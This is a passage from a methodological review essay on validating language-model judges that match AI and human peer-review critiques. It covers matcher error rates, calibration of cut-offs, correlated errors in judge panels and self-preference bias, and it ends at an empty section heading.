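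The effect on coverage is probably much smaller than one would expect from the 59% figure. Jin counts both partial and exact matches, so confusing the two would change the result only if the rule accepted exact matches alone. The rarer errors can matter more. One worked example pairs a complaint about too few test scenes with one about too few competing methods. Both are about a narrow evaluation, but adding scenes would not supply the missing methods, so counting them as a match would wrongly raise coverage.

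The overall error rate is also unclear. The 56 errors are about 8% of the 684 links, but about 25% of the unchecked labels in the later test were wrong. The later papers may have been harder, or the second audit may have been stricter. The breakdown by type comes from one study of papers in a single field, and another pipeline could have a different main weakness.

### The same coverage from different matches

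*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* used GPT-5.5 to extract and match critiques for 50 ICLR submissions and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. The model could read the whole paper while matching. The researchers inspected its output on unusual papers and revised the prompts until the results agreed with their judgement. They report no separate test against human coders, so the final prompts have no published error rate.

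The researchers at first compared praise as well as criticism. In one case, a broad positive statement by Llama 4 Scout, an AI reviewer, matched six separate strengths that human reviewers had listed, so Llama received credit for six observations it had not made individually. The researchers therefore left praise out of the measure. They consider the problem much weaker for criticism, where a match usually depends on a specific limitation or omission.

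That seems plausible, but the researchers don't report how many broad criticisms matched several human ones. Llama often wrote criticism that would fit almost any machine-learning paper, such as a request for a more comprehensive analysis of the method's settings. When the rule allows one critique to have many matches, a remark like that could match several specific complaints.

The same researchers then replaced GPT-5.5 with cheaper matchers and kept the extracted critiques unchanged. Average coverage was 0.36 with embeddings and 0.13 with word overlap, compared with 0.37 with GPT-5.5. Judged by average coverage alone, embeddings would look like an excellent substitute for the language model.

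The two methods often matched different pairs, so at least one of them was wrong about many pairs. Their coverage for individual papers correlated at only 0.50, and agreement between their sets of matched pairs was 0.39. If 0.39 is the number of shared matches divided by all matches found by either method, two equally long lists would share only about 56% of their matches. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that a matcher is accurate, especially for results about particular papers or kinds of criticism.

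This makes it harder to interpret agreement between studies. Kim and colleagues found that a human reviewer raised 25.8% of another's points, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. These figures are close to the 28.58% and 30.85% that Liang and colleagues found in similar journals with an older matcher. But *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* reports a corresponding human figure of only 14% for *Nature Communications*, the journal that published 73 of the 82 papers in Kim and colleagues' study.

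Results for ICLR 2026 differ too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* reports that a human reviewer covers 27% of the other reviewers' criticism, while Gusev measures an overlap of 12.0% between reviewers. Gusev divides the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list, which should, if anything, raise the percentage. Because the samples and formulas differ, the gap doesn't directly measure matching error. The pipelines probably divide reviews differently and match critiques more or less strictly. Gusev checked the grouping of critiques only against other models, so there is no human standard to show which percentage is closer to the truth.

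### Picking the odd one out

All these pipelines ask whether two critiques match. People may find it easier to compare similarities. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025), in *IDEAlign*, showed experts three pieces of text at a time and asked which one differed most from the other two. The researchers then turned these choices into a similarity score for each pair:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\text{times neither } A \text{ nor } B \text{ was the odd one out}}{\text{times } A \text{ and } B \text{ appeared together}}$$

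If A and B appeared together in ten sets of three and the experts chose the third text eight times, their similarity is 0.8.

The texts came from two education tasks. In one, teachers and language models gave feedback on school essays, and seven English teachers made 458 odd-one-out choices. In the other, teachers and language models interpreted what pupils had understood in mathematics lessons, and ten mathematics educators made 640 such choices. The experts were asked to compare the substance of the comments and ignore tone and style.

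Language models then judged the same material by saying whether two texts were similar, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1, or picking the odd one out of three texts. Nam and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking of the pairs matched the experts' ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Essay feedback | Mathematical reasoning |
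|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Embeddings (MiniLM) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1, yes or no | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1, score from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1, odd one out | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Experts' choices, resampled | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The odd-one-out question gave the best result in seven of eight combinations of model and task, and the yes-or-no question gave the worst in seven. The poor yes-or-no results are a concern for critique matching, where pipelines usually need a yes or no for each pair. On essay feedback, GPT-4.1's yes-or-no answers did slightly worse than one of the embedding methods, even though the researchers averaged ten answers for each pair.

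GPT-4.1 also remained well below the experts' resampled choices. That comparison somewhat favours the experts, because resampling reuses judgements from the same group, and a new group of teachers might agree with them less closely.

Extra context did not reliably help the models. The human experts said that information about the essay topic or lesson was useful, but adding it lowered the models' agreement with the experts in five of eight combinations. Scientific critiques could be different, because a matcher may need the paper to see that two reviewers are discussing the same equation. Anyone who builds a pipeline that supplies the whole paper should still test whether this improves the verdicts.

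Writing style affected the language models' similarity scores less than it affected those from embeddings. Nam and colleagues tested this on only two texts, which had low similarity scores, by making them more formal without changing their content. The scores then rose by 17% to 82% with five embedding methods and by 5% with GPT-4.1, but fell by 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gusev ran a larger test on reviews of 600 ICLR papers. Measured overlap between two human reviews of each paper rose by 0.5 percentage points when a model polished their language, and by 0.9 points when both were rewritten from outlines.

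However, the odd-one-out method cannot replace a match rule. Suppose the three critiques are "no comparison with X", "no comparison with Y" and "the first figure has no labels". Anyone would choose the third as the odd one out, so the first two would appear similar, although they need different experiments. The method always singles out one text, even when all three raise different issues or all three raise the same one. A pipeline would still need a similarity cut-off to decide whether two critiques raise the same issue, and people would have to check that cut-off against the rule.

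The results also come from a single study of educational comments, which averaged about 140 words. Each comment could contain several points, so the experts were often comparing whole sets of advice. Matching single critiques might be easier because there is less text to compare, or harder because one missing name can change the answer.

### Publishing scores before people have checked them

Model-made verdicts can quickly become published results. One example comes from The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research papers publicly. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluations with those of human experts on 60 working papers in economics and social science. Part of the project tests whether a model finds the issues the experts considered most important.

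For the human side of this comparison, The Unjournal's evaluation managers summarize the experts' comments as a list of key issues and mark each as necessary, optional but important, or unsure. GPT-5.2 Pro writes its own list of issues for the same paper. The same model then compares the two lists and gives each human issue a match quality as a percentage.

The project's online chapter on these comparisons, *Results*, counts a human issue as covered if its match quality is at least 30%. A second, weighted measure averages the match quality of all the human issues. If a paper has five human issues with match qualities of 90%, 40%, 30%, 0% and 0%, coverage is 60% but the weighted figure is 32%. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but a match quality of 30% has no clear meaning until people have looked at examples and decided which ones raise the same issue.

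The chapter also uses "precision" to mean both the share of the model's issues that match a human concern and the share that are substantive rather than generic or spurious. The first share can be low simply because the managers left a valid point out of their summary, as *Results* warns. Human coders would need a separate question for each meaning.

The chapter calls the scores preliminary and says that human validation is under way, but the project's conclusions already draw on them. The front page of Klotzbücher and colleagues' paper, dated 27 April 2026, lists GPT-5 Pro's uneven success at finding experts' concerns as one of the model's consistent weaknesses, and mentions no completed human check of the matching. Until people have coded a sample, a low coverage score could mean either that the model missed an expert's concern or that it raised the concern and the matcher failed to recognise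 it.

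## Does agreement between model judges show that they are right?

To support a matcher without using human coders, researchers often run it twice and report how often its verdicts repeat, or run another model and report how often the two agree. High agreement rules out some problems, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Repeated runs and other models

Repeated runs of one model, such as Jin's two runs of an auditing model, measure how stable its judgments are, not whether they are right. Swapping the order of the two texts, as Byun and colleagues did, is a slightly harder test of stability.

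*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested models that score school essays, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs to the researchers' choice of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The scores were consistent, but each model erred in its own direction, so averaging more runs only "sharpens a biased estimate". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of reproducing the verdict from 50 runs. Repeated runs can therefore show which verdict a model usually gives, but that verdict may still be wrong.

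Agreement between models from different developers rules out more alternative explanations, because a quirk of one model is unlikely to appear in all of them. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four model judges ranked models' answers to legal tasks in almost exactly the same order, with a coefficient of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper suggests that this is because the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That is plausible, but the judges would also produce similar rankings if they all favoured longer answers.

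In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.41, while human annotators reached only 0.09 to 0.14. Yet even the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human average. The judges' agreement with each other was therefore a poor guide to their agreement with people. The low correlation doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because the annotators agreed so little that their average was a noisy standard.

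### Two panels in one study

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues used one panel of judges for matching and another for validity. A language model inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The errors included misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, broken equations and contradictions between the abstract and the body. Twelve AI systems then reviewed altered and clean copies of the papers.

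The detection panel consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge received a review and the record of inserted errors, then voted on whether the review had detected each error. All three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. The validity panel, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Flash, assessed general complaints about the clean copies. Its judges received the whole paper and classified each complaint as a real issue, a false alarm or ambiguous.

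The correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 for detection and 0.32 to 0.58 for validity are Pearson's r, calculated for each pair of judges from votes coded as 0 or 1. If two judges vote 1 the same number of times, r equals kappa. Zubeldia and colleagues also calculated kappa, which differed from r by at most 0.01 for detection and 0.03 for validity, so the choice of coefficient does not explain the gap between detection and validity.

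They attribute the gap to the answer key. Without one, the validity judges had to decide for themselves whether a minor problem counted as a real issue. This probably explains much of the gap, but the balance of labels may matter too. The detection judges counted roughly 40% of the inserted errors as detected, while the validity panel ruled only about 3% of the leading systems' general complaints clearly false. If two judges each mislabel 2.5% of items at random, their kappa is 0.90 when 40% of the items belong to the rarer category, but 0.52 when only 3% do. If the validity votes separated false alarms from everything else, the rarity of false alarms alone could produce much of the gap.

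One of the researchers also checked the detection verdicts for one astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's votes. The annotator and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions (kappa 0.914). In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the annotator rejected. The published rates imply that the panel counted 46 detections and the annotator 41, so about 11% of the panel's matches were false by the annotator's standard. This is only one paper and one annotator, but it shows that errors can run in one direction even when kappa is above 0.90.

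When the judges split or were unsure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided again with the full paper and upheld the majority in 92.3% of cases. Claude had already voted on the original panel, so this is not independent confirmation. More generally, Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the judges with each other cannot reveal a preference that all three share, such as one for a certain style of review.

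### 660 matches against eight

In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei asked two models to match critiques with no planted errors to serve as an answer key, and the models' verdicts barely overlapped. They took ten papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had language models generate 256 critiques of each. They split the human reviews into 178 separate issues and corrected these by hand. Pairing every AI critique with every human issue from the same paper gives 45,568 pairs (256 × 178).

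Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimated the probability that each pair expressed the same concern. At a cut-off of 0.70, Sol found 660 matches and DeepSeek found eight. Kappa was 0.015. Those three numbers are enough to reconstruct the full table:

| | Sol: same | Sol: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: same | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek: different | 655 | 44,905 | 45,560 |
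| Total | 660 | 44,908 | 45,568 |

The models gave the same verdict on 98.6% of pairs, which overstates their agreement when reported alone, while the kappa of 0.015, close to the zero expected from guessing, understates it. Five of DeepSeek's eight matches were also among Sol's, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Even if all eight had been, kappa could not have exceeded 0.024, because the two models found such different numbers of matches. The two models may therefore have ranked the pairs in a fairly similar order and disagreed mainly about how high a probability to give them.

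The difference would still change the results greatly. With Sol as the matcher, a pool of 256 critiques per paper covered about 74% of the human issues. DeepSeek's eight matches could cover at most eight of the 178 issues, or 4.5%. No completed human check shows which model was more accurate.

DeepSeek also had a different prompt, so the wording may account for some of the collapse. Parsa and Rezaei limit their conclusion to the two setups they tested and did not use DeepSeek's verdicts in their main results.

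### Why a cut-off does not carry over

A cut-off of 0.70 means the same thing for two models only if both are calibrated. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.70 are true matches. Suppose one model gives three pairs probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.60, 0.45 and 0.10. Both models rank the pairs in the same order, but at a cut-off of 0.70 the first finds two matches and the second finds none.

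If p is the first model's probability for a pair, and the second model's is always g(p) for some increasing function g, then the two models give the same verdicts when

$$\tau_2 = g(\tau_1)$$

where τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub> are their cut-offs. In the example, 0.70 for the first model corresponds to something between 0.10 and 0.45 for the second. Real models don't rank pairs identically, and nobody knows g in advance, so researchers need labelled pairs to set a cut-off for each model.

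The probabilities that models state are often poorly calibrated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.16 to 0.27 between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for a calibrated measure. A cut-off can fail even when the model stays the same. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) chose cut-offs that gave 95% accuracy on English questions, but they did not carry over to other languages. A cut-off reset with 200 labelled items in the new language gave 94.7% accuracy on other items in that language. Wu's cut-off of 0.65 would also need retesting if the developer replaced the underlying model.

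Comparing rankings would give better evidence of whether Sol and DeepSeek understand critiques the same way. Parsa and Rezaei kept the original probabilities, so they could count how many of Sol's 660 matches are among the 660 pairs that DeepSeek rated highest.

### Models that err in the same places

A matcher chooses between only two labels, so two matchers that are both wrong about a pair must agree. Whether their agreement is evidence of accuracy therefore depends on how often they are wrong about the same pairs. No study covered here measures this for critiques, but several measure it for other tasks.

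*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice and other tasks. On some benchmarks, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Accurate models had more similar errors than inaccurate ones, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also describes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

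*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to matching, in which judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong for about 0.02%. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, since at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But shared errors remained common on those 179 clearer pairs.

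Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. It compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All four scored essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. On one set of chatbot replies, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels (average weighted kappa of 0.66 and 0.31, respectively).

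The researchers then took the 84 items with graded criteria on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on those items, and 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, 50.3% would have repeated it, given how often each model made that kind of mistake elsewhere. Human raters had disagreed on most of the items that several people had rated, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The result for Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type, was less extreme, at 86.5% against an expected 47.9%.

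### How three judges can outvote the truth

Suppose 20 of 100 pairs of critiques are true matches, and three judges each get 90 verdicts right. Eight of the 80 non-matching pairs are easy to mistake for matches, such as "no comparison with X" and "no comparison with Y".

| Pairs | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 traps | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 traps | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
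| 2 other pairs | wrong | right | right | right |
| 2 other pairs | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 other pairs | right | right | wrong | right |
| 84 other pairs | right | right | right | right |

The majority vote corrects all eight errors that only one judge made, but none of the errors on the traps. On two traps, A and B outvote C, which had the correct answer. The panel reports 28 matches when there are 20, so 29% of its reported matches are false. Its accuracy is 92%, barely above the 90% of each judge, whereas three equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would reach about 97%.

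A and B agree on 96 of the 100 pairs. If half of each judge's individual errors are false matches and half are missed ones, the kappa between A and B is 0.90, but their kappa with the correct answers is only 0.73. A researcher who saw only the 0.90 would greatly overrate the matcher. Relying on unanimous verdicts would not help much either, because six of the 90 are wrong.

Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective number of votes:

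$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example ρ̄ is 0.63, so the three judges carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and an effective number of 2.2. If the correlation stayed at that level, no number of extra judges could raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. Rerunning one model has the same limit: in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which had models predict the results of A/B tests, 16 votes from one judge were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones.

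The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random variation. Hossain and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. A panel can have a high effective number because its members are weak in different ways.

### What panels do improve

A panel removes errors that only one member makes, so it usually does better than its average member. Hossain and colleagues measured this on 400 pairs of chatbot answers, counting tied votes as wrong:

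| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the largest gain in accuracy over its average member, because the small models and the leading ones rarely made the same errors. It was still less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok together. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. GPT, Claude and Grok reached 68.0% by majority vote, which was below their own average of 71%.

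Models from different developers still tend to make similar errors. The errors of leading models from different developers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini made the most similar errors. A matcher that combines one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is therefore less varied than it looks, although it limits the influence of any single model's quirks.

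A panel of judges can do worse than its best member. In one of Kohli's datasets, the nine judges together scored 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares judgements of advertising in chatbot answers, a panel of eight did about as well as its best member. But researchers need correct labels to find out which judge is best, and without them a vote is a reasonable precaution against choosing a bad one.

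Disagreement within a panel also helps to identify difficult pairs. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. Having a person review split votes would catch many errors, but not those on which every model agrees. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) justifies using a third judge by showing that any two of its three judges disagreed on at least 11.1% of decisions.

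The rule for combining votes can change a result as much as the choice of judges. Zubeldia and colleagues recalculated detection rates with one judge removed at a time. In the worst case for Skepthical, the team's own AI reviewer, removing Gemini and counting ties as misses cut its detection rate in astrophysics from 70.6% to 63.3% and its lead over GPT-5.5 from 9.3 points to 2.6.

Requiring unanimity reduces false matches but misses more true ones. In the example with 100 pairs, it would cut the false matches from eight to six but lose four of the 20 true matches. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that four judges were all more lenient than the stricter of its clinicians. Unanimity seemed to work better there than a vote in which ties counted as a pass, but the sample was small and the paper presents this as a hypothesis.

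A panel's high overall agreement with people can also hide poor performance on a rare label. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had three models choose the more acceptable of two English sentences. The models' majority vote agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, more often than a panel of five people did. But on the 19 pairs where people rejected the benchmark's answer, the models rejected it only 11% of the time, compared with 47% for a single person. These rates are rough because there were so few pairs. Critique matching could have this problem too, since its rare label is "same".

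Extra judges do not enlarge the sample either. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treats each vote as an observation with one that treats each item as an observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant only in the test that counted votes. If three judges each label the same 1,000 pairs, a comparison of two critics should treat the 3,000 votes as verdicts on 1,000 pairs.

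## Do model judges favour critiques from their own model family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to treat text from itself or its model family more favourably than the text deserves. A few developers supply most of the leading AI critics and most of the judges, so a matcher often judges critiques written by a model from its own family. If it accepts their matches too readily, the family's critics will appear to find more flaws than they do.

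A judge that usually prefers its own text isn't necessarily biased, because the text may be better. To tell whether it is, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge. For a matcher, that standard is the correct verdict under the match rule. A biased matcher would make more false matches, or miss fewer true ones, when its own family wrote the critique.

### Evidence from judgements of quality

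In an influential early paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. However, Koyama, Wada and colleagues object in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) that asking a model to compare its own text with another model's can't separate bias from a real difference in quality. Several studies from 2026 try to separate the two.

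Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, such as one for an easy way to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the team treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The bias is

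$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

where ρ<sub>own</sub> is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times. For ρ<sub>other</sub>, both answers come from other models, and it is the share of pairs in which the judge chose a designated one of them both times.

Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, at −0.229 (0.193 − 0.422).

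These figures depend on how equal the answers were. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for equality, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. The subtraction also doesn't correct for a judge's general preferences. Pairs of other models' answers count in both directions, so ρ<sub>other</sub> is half the share of pairs on which the judge chose consistently. If a judge favours long answers from any model and also writes long answers, the formula counts that as self-preference.

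Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as writing a text without commas. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a text met each requirement, which is closer to a matcher's task than choosing the better of two answers. For requirements that a text had failed, the team calculated

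$$R = \frac{\text{share wrongly passed when the judge wrote the text}}{\text{average share wrongly passed when an unrelated model wrote it}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient to all models has an R of about 1. In the instruction-following test, R ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges were significantly above 1. In a test on computer code, most judges had an R above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

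GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so the 20 is a ratio between small error rates and is less alarming than it looks. Some of it may also arise because a model that misreads a programming problem can write faulty code, then approve that code after misreading the problem again. This raises the model's score just as favouritism would, but hiding who wrote the code would not correct it. Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they gave yes-or-no verdicts.

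In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

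The team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06), compared with 0.18 when those two judges were included. Individual judges varied widely in both directions, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased.

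In a second experiment, the team told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, whether or not the label was true. The team repeated the experiment with research proposals that a model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

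These results fit the idea that a judge favours text it takes to be its own. Chae and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation by Wataoka and colleagues (2024), that judges favour text they find predictable. The story ingredients are a poor test of the second explanation for ordinary critiques, because every model used the same sentences. A critic's wording could still affect a judge that sees no label.

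### AI text against human text

A model judge can also favour AI-written text in general. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare anonymous literature reviews on AI topics that matched their expertise. Across about 3,000 judgements, the researchers ranked the human-written reviews first on overall usefulness, and the AI systems won 23% of the decisive comparisons against those reviews. Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, judged 500 of the comparisons and ranked the human-written reviews eighth out of ten.

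This reversal isn't mainly a preference for Alibaba's models, since Qwen ranked GPT-5.2 first. Without the human drafts, Qwen's ranking differs from the experts' only by two swaps between neighbours. Each swap moves an Alibaba system up one place, one past Claude Opus 4.5 and the other past OpenAI Deep Research. The experts had rated the two systems in each pair almost equally, so the swaps are only slight evidence of family preference. The human drafts fell much further, and choosing a judge from another developer would probably not prevent that.

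A similar preference in matching would distort comparisons between AI and human critics. But Zhao and colleagues measured which draft was more useful, and a model can rate a critique poorly for its style and still recognise the issue it raises. We therefore cannot use these studies of quality to estimate the size of the effect on same-issue verdicts.

### Evidence from judgements of similarity

The study by Koyama and colleagues is a little closer to matching, because its judges could compare each text with a reference. Twelve models that process images wrote captions for 4,500 pictures, then scored their own and one another's captions. The researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and compared the judges' scores for the same model's captions. All twelve judges scored their own captions higher than the average judge did, even when they had human-written captions to compare with. LLaVA-1.5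 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models. The adjusted scores measure only how much each judge differed from the others, so they can't be converted into a number of wrong verdicts.

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) took photographs from an online forum and paired a model's critique of each with a human one. Four judges chose the more useful critique in each pair, then rated from 1 to 5 how similar the two were in substance.

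GPT-4o judged the critiques of two small open models more useful than the human ones in 73% and 81% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did so in 9% to 12%. The team notes that many open models train on GPT-4o's outputs, so GPT-4o may have been favouring its own style in other models' text. If so, grouping models by developer alone would miss some family relationships.

On similarity the judges largely agreed, and any two of them were within one point on 98% of pairs. Their average ratings for two of the strongest critics allow a rough check for self-preference:

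| Judge | Kimi-K2.6's critiques | GPT-5.5's critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.54 | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 2.77 | 2.97 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.29 | 2.48 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.5's difference is smaller than those of Gemini and Claude, but it should be larger if GPT-5.5 had overrated the similarity of its own critiques to human ones. The smaller difference is only weak evidence against self-preference in matching, because the comparison covers 100 photographs and the judges rated whole critiques that could raise several issues.

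In the same study, GPT-4o rated the small models' critiques as 0.5 to 0.7 points more similar to the human ones than Gemini and Claude did. Human ratings suggest that this gap reflects strictness in Gemini and Claude rather than bias in GPT-4o. Two annotators rated 150 of the pairs, including 50 with critiques by one of the small models, Qwen2-VL. On those 50 pairs, the annotators' average was 2.43, compared with 2.44 for GPT-4o, 1.90 for Claude and 1.72 for Gemini. The annotators' agreement with each other was modest, with an alpha of 0.43, so their ratings are only a rough standard.

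### A direct test on planted errors

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes a direct test of whether judges credit their own family with too many detections. Its panel had one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and eight of the AI reviewers used models from only one of these developers. For each of the eight, the researchers compared the judge from the same family with the other two:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{same}} - \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2}$$

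Here r<sub>same</sub> is the share of planted errors that the same-family judge counted as detected, and r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the other judges' shares. Self-preference would make Δ positive. Δ averaged −1.37 percentage points for astrophysics papers (95% confidence interval −2.41 to −0.39) and −0.17 points for machine-learning papers (−0.97 to 0.66). Adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall made almost no difference.

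This is good evidence against a large average self-preference on planted errors, but weaker evidence about individual families. Four of the eight reviewers used Claude, so Claude counts for half of the average, and Yang and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model tended to favour other models' answers. A negative bias in Claude could partly cancel out a positive one in GPT or Gemini. The intervals for single reviewers were too wide to show whether this happened.

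The test also can't detect leniency towards AI reviews if all three judges share it. Free-form critiques leave a judge more room for interpretation than planted errors do. None of the studies discussed here measured false and missed matches between free-form critiques separately for each author, so the size of any self-preference in judging such critiques is unknown.

### How self-preference could affect matching

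A judge might favour critiques from its own model family because their phrasing is familiar. Suppose a human reviewer writes "this could just be noise", and an AI critic from the judge's family writes "the reported gains lack robustness across random seeds". The judge might have used almost the same words, so it might readily accept them as a paraphrase of the human's remark. If a critic from another family writes "run it again and see if it holds", the judge might miss the match. Crediting only the first critic would be unfair, even though the judge is right that the first critique matches.

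Vague critiques are easier to misjudge. If a critic writes that "the evaluation needs more rigour", the judge has to guess what is missing. Models from one family may tend to mean the same thing by that phrase, such as repeated runs or statistical tests. A judge from the critic's family could therefore assume the critic meant repeated runs and report a match with a reference critique about them. Under a rule based on fixes, that match is false because the critic never mentioned repeated runs.

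The reference critiques may also come from the judge's family. In *FLAWS*, for example, the model that inserted an error also judged whether a reviewer had found it. A critic from the same family may describe a flaw in nearly the same terms as the reference, which makes the match easier to recognise. It may also find more of the flaws, if models of one family insert the kinds of error they notice. Those extra matches are real, so researchers would need references from another source to remove the advantage, because relabelling the verdicts would not change it.

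Bias can also enter before matching, when a model chooses which critiques to keep. In Parsa and Rezaei's study, a selector chose critiques from its own model 319 times out of 320, though it wasn't judging whether critiques raised the same issue.

Favouritism and familiar wording don't always lead a judge to the same errors. A match usually raises the critic's score, but it lowers the score when a pipeline rewards new findings. In that case, a judge that favours its own family would report fewer matches for it, while a judge misled by familiar wording would still report more. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a judge the same pairs twice and changing only whether a match raises or lowers the score.

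### Two equal critics with different scores

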